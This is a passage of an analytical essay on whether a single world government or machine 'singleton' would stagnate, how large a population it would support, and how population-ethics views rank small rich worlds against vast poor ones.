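A closer comparison is between periods when China was divided and periods when it was united. Confucianism, Taoism and several other schools of thought flourished during the Warring States period, before China was first unified in 221 BC. Turchin also cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when China was divided and stopped developing when it was united.

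Yasheng Huang, who studies China's political and economic history, has compiled a database of 10,350 Chinese inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD. In his data, inventiveness declines after the period between the Han and Sui dynasties (220 to 580), according to a Jesus College, Cambridge, account of his lecture. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang calls that period China's "European moment" because of its political fragmentation, intellectual freedom and constant warfare.

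Huang gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major breakthrough when counting inventions. China also changed in ways other than political unity. According to an abstract of another of his talks, from the University of Oxford, the country became more stable but less inventive after the imperial civil service examination made it more uniform. The decline may therefore owe more to uniform education than to a single government, and a singleton could exist without uniform education.

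Division alone was not enough for an industrial revolution. China did not have one between 221 BC and 1911, though it was united for only 1,142 of those 2,132 years. In a passage quoted by Heller in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, Scheidel replies that an occasional large empire was enough to derail development. If he is right, even a temporary singleton could do lasting damage. But his reply also makes his theory harder to test, because it can explain a failure to innovate in both divided and united periods.

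The size of the rivals seems to matter too. Koyama points out that the city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy became rich but were too small to keep paying for their defence against larger neighbours. Even in Europe the benefits were slow to appear, and much of western Europe remained behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after Rome fell.

#### No empire was a singleton

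Rome and China both had neighbours they could fight, trade with and learn from, so a singleton would be more isolated than either. But the comparison may be too pessimistic in other respects, because these empires had premodern economies and no modern science, whereas a singleton that formed today would inherit laboratories, universities and a worldwide habit of research. Even if unity prevented modern science from emerging in China, it might not end science where it already exists.

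### Would technology stagnate?

Technology probably depends less on outside rivals than do institutions or moral views. Companies and laboratories already compete within countries, and a singleton could let them compete across the world. Assadi distinguishes competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as businesses competing for customers, from competition that nobody chose. A singleton could have plenty of the first kind. Bostrom adds that a machine singleton might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a design, keep the best ones and vary those again. It could also fund research that no single country would want to pay for because the benefits spread too widely.

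A singleton would lack a military reason to innovate. Chase's account of gunpowder suggests that weapons development would slow the most, which might be good, although some military research also has civilian uses.

Slower progress might even make civilisation safer. Suppose the ten governments in the earlier example were considering a dangerous technology instead of a useful one, and each again had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it. The chance that at least one adopted it would be 89 per cent. Having many governments makes dangerous ideas, as well as good ones, more likely to be adopted somewhere. This matters a great deal if some inventions could devastate civilisation, as in Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn.

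However, delay helps only if people use the extra time to reduce the risks. If civilisation has to get through 100 inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of ruining it, its chance of surviving them all is 37 per cent whether they arrive over a century or a millennium. If the longer period lets people halve each risk, the chance rises to 61 per cent. But a slower civilisation would spend more time exposed to dangers it could not yet prevent, such as asteroids.

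Delay matters much less than a complete halt. Suppose rivals would discover nearly everything worth knowing in 1,000 years, while a singleton would take 10,000. If civilisation lasted a billion years, the extra 9,000 would be less than 0.001 per cent of its history. People living during those years might still die of diseases that faster research would have cured. But if research stopped altogether, nobody would ever get the remaining benefits.

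Forethought uses "technological maturity" for the point at which society has made essentially every discovery it could make. A singleton that had reached this point could not stagnate technologically in any harmful sense. But a singleton might believe it had reached maturity when it had not, and it would have no neighbour with better technology to show that it was wrong.

### Would institutions stagnate?

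Rivalry between states can force people within a state to cooperate. In Turchin's account, rulers want absolute power, elites want to avoid contributing to the state, and ordinary people want to avoid taxes and military service. Strong neighbours make all of them compromise, because a state that can't cooperate internally may disappear. This happened to Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours divided up in the eighteenth century. Turchin thinks governments more often copy whatever works for others.

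Without this pressure, rulers would have less reason to accept reforms that weakened them. Suppose a reform would make everyone richer but give the ruler a 1 per cent annual chance of losing power. If refusing it would leave the country so weak that rivals had a 3 per cent annual chance of conquering it, even a selfish ruler should accept the reform. If there are no rivals, refusing is safer. Hanson similarly expects politicians to put more effort into internal conflicts and into winning privileges for themselves and their allies as outside threats weaken.

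A singleton could replace part of this pressure with internal diversity. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies in different regions. For example, one region might tax land and another income, and people could move to whichever they preferred. The singleton could then spread the better system.

A region can try a new voting system, but it can't show what would happen if the world authority disbanded its army or chose its leaders differently. The singleton could only try world constitutions one at a time, and everyone would live with the results of each.

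#### Rulers that are not bureaucracies

A machine singleton might avoid the faults of a large bureaucracy but could still decay, since software is one of Hanson's main examples of decay. It might be able to rewrite itself from scratch more easily than a parliament can rewrite the law. But if the machine had been built to preserve its founders' aims, it would have a reason to avoid large changes to itself.

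A singleton that consisted only of a universal moral code would have no bureaucracy but might be even harder to reform. Nobody would have the authority to amend the code, and its followers might penalise anyone who acted on a proposed improvement before everyone else had agreed.

More recently, Hanson has worried about a world government that works too well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, another Overcoming Bias post, he says a world government based on any existing form of government probably wouldn't last long. He thinks futarchy, his own invention, might do much better. Under futarchy, people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If the goal were to preserve the government for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy, Hanson thinks the government might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. Nobody would be in a position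 to change its purpose, even if its procedures were excellent.

### Would moral views stagnate?

Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against opponents, as Forethought points out, and a world dictator would never have to do so. It may also depend on one generation replacing another. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances this way, because older scientists rarely change their minds. If the same is true of morality, moral progress could stop once people can design new minds to share the views they already hold.

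Debate and new generations don't require rival states. A democratic singleton could protect free speech and let each generation form its own opinions, and having many rivals doesn't guarantee that a country will do either.

Rivals can, however, offer dissenters somewhere to go. A writer whose government bans her work may be able to publish it abroad, but under a singleton she would have no other jurisdiction to try. Still, political division does not always protect dissenters. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade launched by the pope killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350, even though Europe had many rulers, because religious authority crossed their borders.

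Competition between states also selects for moral views that help societies survive and expand, whether or not they are right. These may include militarism and contempt for outsiders. Hanson nevertheless considers this selection valuable. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that weak government used to leave plenty of room for competition, which helped to keep cultures biologically adaptive, and that stronger government could let customs drift in harmful directions for longer. In his example of the self-preserving futarchy, this drift gradually leads a contented population towards extinction.

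A singleton might therefore change its moral views a great deal without improving them. With no rivals, it could safely abandon cruel customs that rivalry had made necessary, but it would also lose an early warning that its new customs were unsustainable.

### Would a ruler tolerate strong internal rivals?

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any internal threat to its supremacy. If its regions could force it to change and it could not stop them, it would no longer be a singleton. Internal competition can therefore correct a singleton only in ways that it, or the rules that bind it, allow.

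European history suggests that rulers rarely choose to create strong checks on their own power. In Koyama's account, medieval kings were too weak to raise taxes as they pleased, so they had to bargain with their nobles. The Church had its own authority, and some cities became independent. Parliaments developed from this division of power, which rulers accepted largely because they could not end it. Scheidel thinks a surviving Roman Empire would have resembled the Byzantine Empire, which regulated its economy, managed its church and never adopted parliaments or self-governing communes. In China, the Qing dynasty was strong enough to persecute dissenting intellectuals through "literary inquisitions".

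A singleton's founders might choose to limit its power if they feared what their successors would do with it. A commenter on Hanson's essay about rot recommends that a world government deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units, so that some can fail without bringing down the rest. If machines enforced this division of powers, later rulers would find it hard to abolish, but they would also find it hard to correct any mistakes the founders had made in it.

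A selfish ruler would probably allow only the competition that benefited him. He could encourage medical laboratories to compete, since he would want their cures, while banning rival parties and stopping any region from trying to govern itself differently. Medicine could then advance quickly for centuries while the institutions and moral views that kept him in power stayed the same.

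## How many people a singleton would support, and for whose benefit

A singleton that can decide which kinds of competition to allow can also enforce a population limit everywhere, so its population could be anything from zero to the Malthusian maximum, depending on what those in charge want.

Even if nobody leaves the Earth, estimates of the number of future lives differ by a factor of more than a million. MacAskill has calculated that a population of ten billion lasting 500 million years would add up to about 5 × 10^16 lives. Geruso and Spears (2023) reply in *With a Whimper* that if the whole world settled at the fertility the United States had in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born.

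### Wants that run out and wants that don't

No ruler could use up a solar system on personal comforts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the rest might go to other wants, some of which have returns that diminish slowly or not at all. Most selfish wants have steeply diminishing returns, so we should expect people to spend a growing share of their wealth on these other wants as they become richer.

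For example, suppose a ruler divides his wealth between personal consumption c and a larger project g, and his satisfaction is ln c + g/K. An extra dollar adds 1/c to his satisfaction if he consumes it and 1/K if he gives it to the project, so he spends on himself until c = K and puts the rest into the project. If K is $1 billion, he spends half of a $2 billion fortune on himself, but only 0.1 per cent of a $1 trillion fortune.

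The size of the population then depends on the ruler's project. A ruler who wanted as many happy lives as possible would fill every habitable place. One who wanted to collect galaxies, or to build ever more shrines to himself, might leave those places nearly empty. One who thought 2,000 blissful copies of himself were twice as good as 1,000 would create a huge population made up of his own copies. A ruler with no such project might leave most of his resources unused.

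Few people today are driven by wants of this kind. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, are an exception. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, on this view, the fall in family size has arguably been a great loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

The very rich do not seem to become much more generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence about how the ruler of a solar system would behave, because he would have far less left to buy for himself. But new technology may create more things for him to buy for himself.

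### Rulers who don't need their people

Governments have so far had practical reasons to want a large and healthy population. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that healthy, contented people work more productively, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. A government that relied on machines and a few AI companies instead of its people would lose these reasons.

A singleton would also need fewer people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone running an organisation that large has to persuade its staff that the work is at least acceptable, whereas a small group with a machine workforce could skip this step. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) raises a similar concern that machines might take over the discretion officials have in individual cases. It warns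 that AI could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain, or a state too weak to govern.

In the theory of political survival, leaders buy their supporters' loyalty, and the best way to do so depends on how many supporters they need. Suppose a ruler has $1 trillion to spend on staying in power. If he depends on 100 people, he can give them $10 billion each. If he depends on a billion people, he can give them only $1,000 each, and he would do better to spend the money on clean air and medical research if that spending is worth $5,000 to each person. With a loyal machine army, he might depend on nobody, and then he would not need to buy support in either way.

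Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful because a similar prediction has failed before. Marx saw real pressures towards low wages and concentrated power, and concluded that capitalism would end in crisis. Wages are now far higher and political power more widely shared than in his time, and Goldstein and Salib largely credit liberal institutions such as property rights and democratic government. The precedent is encouraging, but it comes from a period when employers needed workers and states needed soldiers. If the institutions succeeded partly because ordinary people could strike or refuse to fight, they may work less well once machines can replace those people.

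A ruler who doesn't need his subjects still has no particular reason to get rid of them. If he controlled all of the Sun's energy, he could leave the Earth its present sunlight and give up almost none of that energy. Even slight concern for existing people might be enough for him to keep them alive and comfortable, though it would give him no reason to create more.

### Votes and shares

Citizens who share power have their own reasons to limit the population. Suppose a world government pays out $1,000 trillion a year equally among ten billion people, so that each gets $100,000. If machines do nearly all the work and research, another ten billion people would add almost nothing to the total, but they would cut each person's payment to $50,000 and hold half the votes.

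In January 2026, Forethought proposed fixed voting weights for its coalition of democracies, which address the incentive to create people for their votes. If every citizen had one vote in a coalition of two countries with 60 million and 40 million citizens, the smaller country might double its population in a year with digital citizens and take control without breaking any rule. The larger country would have to add citizens too, and both would then be creating people for their votes. Giving each country one vote would stop this competition, but around 100 small countries would then each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

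Fixed weights, here 60 and 40, would remove the reward for population growth but become less fair as populations changed. If the smaller country doubled its population every year for ten years while the other stayed the same, it would have about 41 billion citizens but still only 40 per cent of the vote. Each of them would have about a thousandth of the voting weight of a citizen of the other country. Forethought acknowledges this tension. Its arrangement would be temporary, but countries that the old weights favoured would have strong reason to resist new ones.

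Such disputes have some precedent. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank began with weighted voting at the end of the Second World War, and developing countries were pushing against weighted voting by the 1960s and 1970s.

Fixed national weights also wouldn't stop a party from multiplying its supporters within a country. A constitution could limit the population by capping births and copies. Or it could allow growth but require people to divide their votes among any copies or children they created, which would leave the newcomers with little power. Either way, the first generation of voters would decide the position of everyone who came later.

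### One culture with too few children

A singleton's population could also end up small without anyone wanting it to. About two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is too low to keep the population from eventually shrinking, and annual births worldwide peaked in 2014. Geruso and Spears followed the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and then assumed that every country settled at the same low fertility. Under their assumptions, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 as follows.

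| Children per woman | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 2240 | 2280 |

The world last had so few as 10 million births a year in about 800 BC.

Geruso and Spears don't expect this arithmetic to hold until the last couple has only one child, but they find no sign of a natural floor at two children. In 27 countries with reliable records, women in some generation born in 1950 or later averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lifetimes, and in none of these countries has the average risen above two again. They also cite Raftery and Ševčíková's forecast of a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will stay below replacement until 2300. The 27 countries are weaker evidence than they seem, because the records cover few generations and the countries all went through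 similar economic and cultural changes at around the same time.

Geruso and Spears doubt that a high-fertility group like the Hutterites would eventually outnumber everyone else in a multipolar world. "High fertility" used to mean about six children per woman and now often means 2.5, and many children leave the groups they were born into. They cite one study in which fertility differences between groups raised average fertility by only about 4 per cent in low-fertility populations, and a simulation in which a minority with persistently high fertility took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

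A singleton with a single global culture might also close off this route, since no group could live under its own laws or raise its children apart from everyone else's schools and entertainment. But a singleton doesn't have to impose one culture. Rivalry among about two hundred independent states has also not prevented fertility from falling so far, so a singleton would at most remove a slow and uncertain remedy.

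#### Could a world government raise the birth rate?

Geruso and Spears argue that if a larger population benefits everyone, for example through new ideas, no family or country has enough incentive to provide it. Unlike today's states, a singleton could collect all the benefits and pay parents accordingly.

Governments that have tried to raise fertility have had little success, though. Sweden, Norway and Finland each spend about twice the share of national income on family benefits that the United States does, yet in 2019 Sweden's fertility only equaled the American rate of 1.70 births per woman, and Norway's and Finland's were lower, at 1.53 and 1.35. Coercion has caused great suffering and may have achieved little. When China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, fertility had already fallen to about 2.5, and Geruso and Spears reject the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million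 births.

All of these policies depended on persuading or forcing people to have more or fewer children. A singleton that could make digital minds, or raise children from artificial wombs, could choose the size of its population without needing parents to agree. Low fertility would then matter only if the population fell too far before anyone developed either technology.

### Forbidding settlement

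A singleton that stayed near the Sun could support only a limited population, and Hanson thinks many singletons would choose to stay. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that a strong world government would be tempted to ban interstellar colonies because independent colonies could let their populations explode, change their values, and undercut industries at home. They would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

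Including distant colonists as equals in decisions would slow everything down, and a single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo the success of controlling all the others. If each colony has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying loyal, the chance that all stay loyal is 37 per cent for 1,000 colonies and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000.

Others would limit settlement for different reasons. One speaker in *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a dialogue posted on LessWrong, would forbid even Martian colonies until a world government could manage them, arguing that distance would otherwise permanently divide humanity into competing factions. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space risks catastrophic wars between planets and totalitarian rule on Earth and in space. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, in *Brightening the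 Skies*, takes these dangers seriously but would reduce them with stronger institutions. He would start with a larger role for the United Nations or a World Space Agency and eventually establish a federation of planets.

A ban would have to work for as long as the singleton lasted. A commenter on Hanson's essay points out that people still escape from North Korea and asks what kind of tyranny could prevent all escapes forever.

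#### Fear of aliens

A singleton that stayed small would also be at a great disadvantage if it met an expanding alien civilisation. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate that this could happen in about 200 million to two billion years, and that each such civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe at about 50 per cent if intelligent life on Earth dies out and never returns. Both estimates are highly speculative, since nobody has observed aliens.

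Hanson suspects that a government with more immediate concerns would give such a distant danger little weight. Even very slight impatience would make it negligible. A ruler who valued each year one ten-millionth less than the year before would give a disaster 200 million years away about two billionths of its full weight (e^−20).

A more patient ruler might want to expand, and a larger population could share the cost of defence. Geruso and Spears compare paying to deflect an asteroid in a world of ten billion people and in a world of ten million. If income per person is the same, a 0.1 per cent tax in the larger world raises twice as much as a 50 per cent tax in the smaller one. But this advantage depends on people producing the output. A singleton whose factories ran themselves could send machines to occupy the surrounding galaxies and build defences there, without settling any people. Fear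 of aliens is therefore a better reason to acquire territory than to increase the population.

### Who would be in charge

If so much depends on what rulers want, their character matters. MacAskill argues in the same Forethought essay that people who seize world power are more likely than average to have "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy. He thinks such a dictator would be more likely than an average person to do extremely bad things, such as torturing his enemies for entertainment.

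The essay gives little evidence for the claim. Its bibliography lists two pieces on the psychology of dictators, a *Scientific American* article and a web article from 2020. It lists no study that compares the personalities of people who won power with those of people who failed or never tried. Diagnoses of historical dictators also usually come from people who never examined them. Still, the reasoning is plausible, because ruthlessness helps in a violent struggle for power and kind people are less likely to enter one. It applies less clearly to someone who gains power by running the first successful AI project or by inheriting an office.

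The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are dangerously cruel and that a cruel person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to become dictator. About 17 per cent of dictators would then be cruel (0.2/1.19), which is about 17 times the risk if we chose a ruler at random.

A cruel or vain ruler might create a vast population of servants or admirers. He could also design them to be loyal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could build digital minds that never complain about serving others. Such a population could seem content while existing only for the ruler's benefit.

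#### One ruler, a hundred, or everyone

Sharing power among more people makes it more likely that some of them want something unusual, such as large numbers of good lives in distant galaxies. Suppose one person in 1,000 wants this, and we choose equally powerful rulers at random.

| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one wants it | Average share of power held by those who do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
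| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

The average share is the same in each row. Under a single ruler, such a person has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting everything, while under a broad democracy they almost certainly get a small share. Democracy is therefore better only if those people can then persuade the others or trade with them, or if it excludes rulers whom a struggle for power has selected for cruelty. A narrow elite that won power by force would also have been selected for cruelty, and might contain nobody to trade with.

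Forethought argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Going from one person to 100 million increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it roughly tenfold. Forethought also worries that a world democracy might vote for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AI coalition. But people who agree with a survey question might not vote to abolish elections, and fully democratic publics may disagree less than these figures suggest about how a world government should work.

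A democratic public could choose policies that lead to either a small or a large population. Voters who wanted to protect their share of common wealth might limit births and the copying of people. But if they thought having children was a basic right and refused to limit it, a few people who copied themselves freely could produce almost the entire future population. Most of the people affected would have no say in either case, because they wouldn't exist yet.

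### Trading distant galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, trade is the most likely way to reach one. In their example, most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get almost everything they want, because people who only want a good life near home lose almost nothing by giving up distant galaxies.

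Suppose that 100 people rule the world jointly and each owns 1 per cent of every galaxy. Ninety of them care only about the Milky Way. The other ten always want more, and one of them is an altruist who wants as many good lives as possible. The ten can trade their shares of the Milky Way for the ninety's shares of all the other galaxies. If they divide those galaxies equally, the altruist's share of them rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The tenfold increase matches a rough guess in the Forethought essay that altruists are about ten times as common among people who always want more as in the general population.

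Even the original 1 per cent could support an immense population. Suppose the singleton eventually controls a million galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. That number of galaxies is within the range Hanson and colleagues give for an expanding civilisation.

- The altruist's 1 per cent contains 10,000 galaxies, or 10^15 stars. With ten billion people around each star, it supports 10^25 people at a time, more than a million billion times the present population.
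- If the other owners keep a million people in each of the remaining 990,000 galaxies, they support about 10^12.

Almost everyone would then live in the altruist's territory, even though the selfish owners would have 99 per cent of the resources. But someone who wanted as many good lives as possible would still regard this as a loss of 99 per cent of the good lives that could have existed. If the altruist had 10 per cent of the resources instead, they could support 10^26 people.

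Trade helps much less when both sides would always want more resources. Two people who want to devote the whole universe to different gods can't do much better than splitting it, even though their views look similar. A majority could also forbid what a minority values most, for instance by banning digital minds in galaxies that no voter would ever visit. If only a few people hold power, there may be no altruist among them.

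Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. A singleton could in principle outlaw such threats and enforce contracts for as long as it lasted, which rivals would find much harder. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that did this reliably, or that it would be stable.

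The date of the bargain also matters. People who are still fairly poor by future standards might be satisfied with a secure and comfortable life, and agree to leave the distant galaxies to others. Once they have that life, the only wants left to bargain over may be ones that can never be fully satisfied, and they may insist on keeping the galaxies.

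## How the outcomes compare in value

In that division of the galaxies, almost everyone lives in the altruist's territory. Whether the larger population is also worth more depends on how we weigh the number of lives against their quality. The same problem arises when we compare a multipolar world that has a vast, poor population with a singleton that has a small, rich one, and philosophers have several incompatible answers to it.

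### Views about population

The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who exists. A life at the neutral level counts as zero, and a worse life as negative. The average view divides this total by the number of people. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds that amount.

Suppose one world has 10 people with a welfare of 10 each, and another has 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 each. The second is better on the total view (1,000 against 100), and the first is better on the average view. With a critical level of 2, the first world scores 80 and the second scores −1,000.

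Each view has consequences that most people find hard to accept. The total view ranks any population, however good its lives, below a sufficiently large population whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

The average view avoids it, but can count adding miserable lives as an improvement. If a million people live in torment at −10, adding a second million at −9 raises the average to −9.5. The critical-level view can rank a population of bad lives above a larger population of good ones. With a critical level of 2, a million people with lives worth 1 each count as −1 million, which is worse than the −700,000 for 100,000 people in misery at −5 each.

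Many people would rather not count extra lives at all. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) use an argument by John Broome to explain why this view is hard to maintain. Suppose adding a person with a welfare of 5 makes the world neither better nor worse, and neither does adding the same person with a welfare of 6. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good. But the second must be better, because it contains the same people, and one of them is better off while nobody is worse off.

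Another approach is to compare only how the two outcomes affect people who exist in both. Kuruc and colleagues show that this can lead in a circle:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | does not exist |
| Y | 9 | does not exist | 9 |
| Z | does not exist | 11 | 0 |

Person 1 is the only one in both X and Y, and is better off in X, so X is better than Y. Person 3 is better off in Y than in Z, so Y is better than Z. Person 2 is better off in Z than in X, so Z is better than X.

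Even without the circle, the approach would give little guidance here. A child conceived a moment later would be a different person, so a singleton and a multipolar world would soon have no inhabitants in common.

### A model with fixed resources

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how much the choice of view matters. Suppose a world has resources R, which support R/c people at an income of c each. Each life is worth ln(c/c₀), where c₀ is the income at which life is at the neutral level. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Total welfare is

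W = (R/c) · ln(c/c₀)

Raising c makes each life better but allows fewer of them. The derivative of W with respect to c is R(1 − ln(c/c₀))/c², which is zero when ln(c/c₀) = 1. Total welfare therefore peaks when income is about 2.7 times c₀.

The table compares that world with two competitive worlds near the neutral level and a small rich one. The critical level is 0.69, the welfare of someone with an income of 2c₀. The last two columns give each world's score as a percentage of the best possible score on that view. (On the critical-level view, the best income is 5.4c₀.)

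| Income per person | Population, relative to the world at 2.7c₀ | Average welfare | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c₀ | 3.0 | −0.11 | −32% | −482% |
| 1.1c₀ | 2.5 | 0.10 | 24% | −295% |
| 2.7c₀ | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 61% |
| 100c₀ | 0.03 | 4.6 | 13% | 21% |

On the total view, the competitive world at 1.1c₀ is nearly twice as good as the small rich world, although the average person in the rich world has 48 times the welfare. The small rich world ranks first on the average view and second on the critical-level view. On the critical-level view, the world at 1.1c₀ is also worse than an empty universe.

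But on all three views, the world at 2.7c₀ is better than the one at 1.1c₀, which is better than the one at 0.9c₀. Kuruc and colleagues report that rival views of population often support the same policies, though the researchers expect exceptions. Here, all three views imply that incomes just above the neutral level are too low, but they differ on whether a small rich population would be an improvement.

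An outside observer would find it hard to tell an income of 1.1c₀ from one of 0.9c₀, where c₀ is the neutral level. Yet on the total view, that fall of less than a fifth turns a fairly good world into one that is worse than an empty world. The vast poor world is equal in value to the small rich one when its income is about 5 per cent above neutral.

Even at 1.1c₀, competition would have lost three-quarters of the value that the same resources could have produced. Assadi calls this kind of loss "value erosion". A future can be good on balance and still count as an existential catastrophe if it falls drastically short of what was possible. He thinks competition could well cause such a loss, because the traits that help something spread are not always the ones that make it good. He leaves open how good or bad a competitive future would be, and notes that writers disagree.

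#### Does the total view recommend poverty?

In *Optimum population size*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes a theoretical Repugnant Conclusion from a practical one. The practical version says that, among the populations a real world could support, there is always a better one in which lives are barely worth living. The theoretical version extends this claim to every population we can imagine. The total view implies the theoretical version but usually not the practical one. In the model above, a world at 1.01c₀ has 2.7 times as many people as the best world but less than 3 per cent of its value.

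The best income is still rather low. If the neutral income, c₀, were $1,000 a year, a planner who held the total view would aim for $2,700 per person. Greaves finds that the best income is unlikely to be more than a few times c₀. It is between about 1.5 and 2.25 times c₀ under a family of welfare functions that economists often use. Anyone who thinks an ideal world would be much richer has reason to doubt either the total view or their own sense of the neutral level.

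Those functions depend on a number η, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. The logarithm is the special case in which η approaches 1. The best income is c₀ · η^(1/(η−1)). The next table applies the total view to the same worlds.

| η | Best income | World at 0.9c₀ | World at 1.1c₀ | World at 100c₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4c₀ | −23% | 18% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7c₀ | −32% | 24% | 13% |
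| 2 | 2c₀ | −49% | 33% | 4% |

If the value of extra wealth falls slowly enough, the small rich world is better than the poor one even on the total view. Greaves considers values of η from 1.5 to 4 plausible, and the small rich world does worse at all of them than in the logarithmic model. But these estimates are for modern humans, and someone who could buy new kinds of experience or a redesigned mind might gain much more than we would from the thousandth multiple of c₀.

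### What the model leaves out

The most important omission may be the possibility that a world leaves some of its resources unused. If a singleton kept its people at the ideal 2.7c₀ but banned settlement beyond a region with a thousandth of the reachable resources, it would achieve 0.1 per cent of the possible value. A competitive world at 1.1c₀ that used just 1 per cent of the resources would be more than twice as good, on the total view. Competition might waste resources too, as Hanson's colonists do. If incomes are above neutral, the share of resources used to support people can easily matter more than income per person.

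The model also uses the same c₀ for every mind. If a digital mind could live at the neutral level on a hundredth of what a human needs, the same resources would support 100 times as many minds. A competitive world of digital minds at 1.1 times their neutral income would then be worth 24 times as much as the best world of humans, and one at 0.9 times would be 32 times as bad as the best human world is good. A singleton that banned digital minds would prevent the bad outcome but also rule out the good one.

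Incomes in a multipolar world would also be unequal. Suppose the owners of capital consume half of all resources, at 100c₀ each, and workers consume the other half, at 0.9c₀ each. The workers would outnumber the owners by 111 to 1, and total welfare would be about −10 per cent of the peak. The owners would have to consume about 72 per cent of all resources before their good lives outweighed the workers' bad ones.

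People also produce resources. Greaves notes that with a fixed R, the average view recommends a population of one, but in reality a single person could hardly stay alive. She expects average welfare to rise with population at first, because larger societies can specialise, and later to fall because of crowding and scarcity. An extra person affects total welfare by consuming goods, producing goods, and having a life of their own. The best population is the one at which these effects cancel out.

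Philosophers tend to pass over the first part of that curve. The demographer Martin Kolk observes that Parfit concedes in two sentences that extra people might not make others worse off, then spends 59 pages on the case where they do (in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, ed. Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen, 2019). But if machines produce everything, the fixed-resource model is a reasonable approximation, and a tiny population could be very rich.

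The best population remains hard to calculate when production is added. In one of Greaves's examples, it depends on a single number that summarises how productive people are and how much welfare they get from consumption. The best population is about 5,000 when this number is 11 and about 500 trillion when it is 6,300. Adding time need not change the long-run income target. Greaves reports a 1969 model by the economist Partha Dasgupta in which people can save for the future. If output grows less than in proportion to people and capital, the best path settles at a constant population, with the same ratio of income to c₀ as in the fixed-resource case.

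#### How long is a life?

The model treats welfare as a flow and does not account for how it is divided into lives. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that this division could matter a great deal for digital workers, many of whom might live for only one subjective day before a rested copy replaced them.

Suppose each day of life is worth 1, and compare one worker who lives for 10,000 days with 10,000 copies who live for a day each. On the total view, both outcomes are worth 10,000. On a critical-level view that subtracts 1,000 per life, the long life is worth 9,000 and the short lives are worth −999 each, or almost −10 million together. The average view divides by the number of lives, so the long life scores 10,000 and the copies score 1. Supporters of the critical-level or average view could count welfare per day instead, or treat the copies as stages in one life, but they would have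 to choose a way of counting before they could rank a world of such workers.

### Are lives at subsistence worth living?

The sign of the vast poor world's value depends on whether subsistence income is above or below c₀.

A population could last even if its members' lives were bad, because its size depends on whether people survive and reproduce. Someone whose life is below the neutral level can still raise two children. Kolk argues that a very large population with very low welfare would tend to shrink until welfare recovered, but he uses "welfare" to mean access to material resources. The link between welfare and population size is even weaker for digital minds, because owners decide how many to run according to what the minds earn.

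#### What surveys can show

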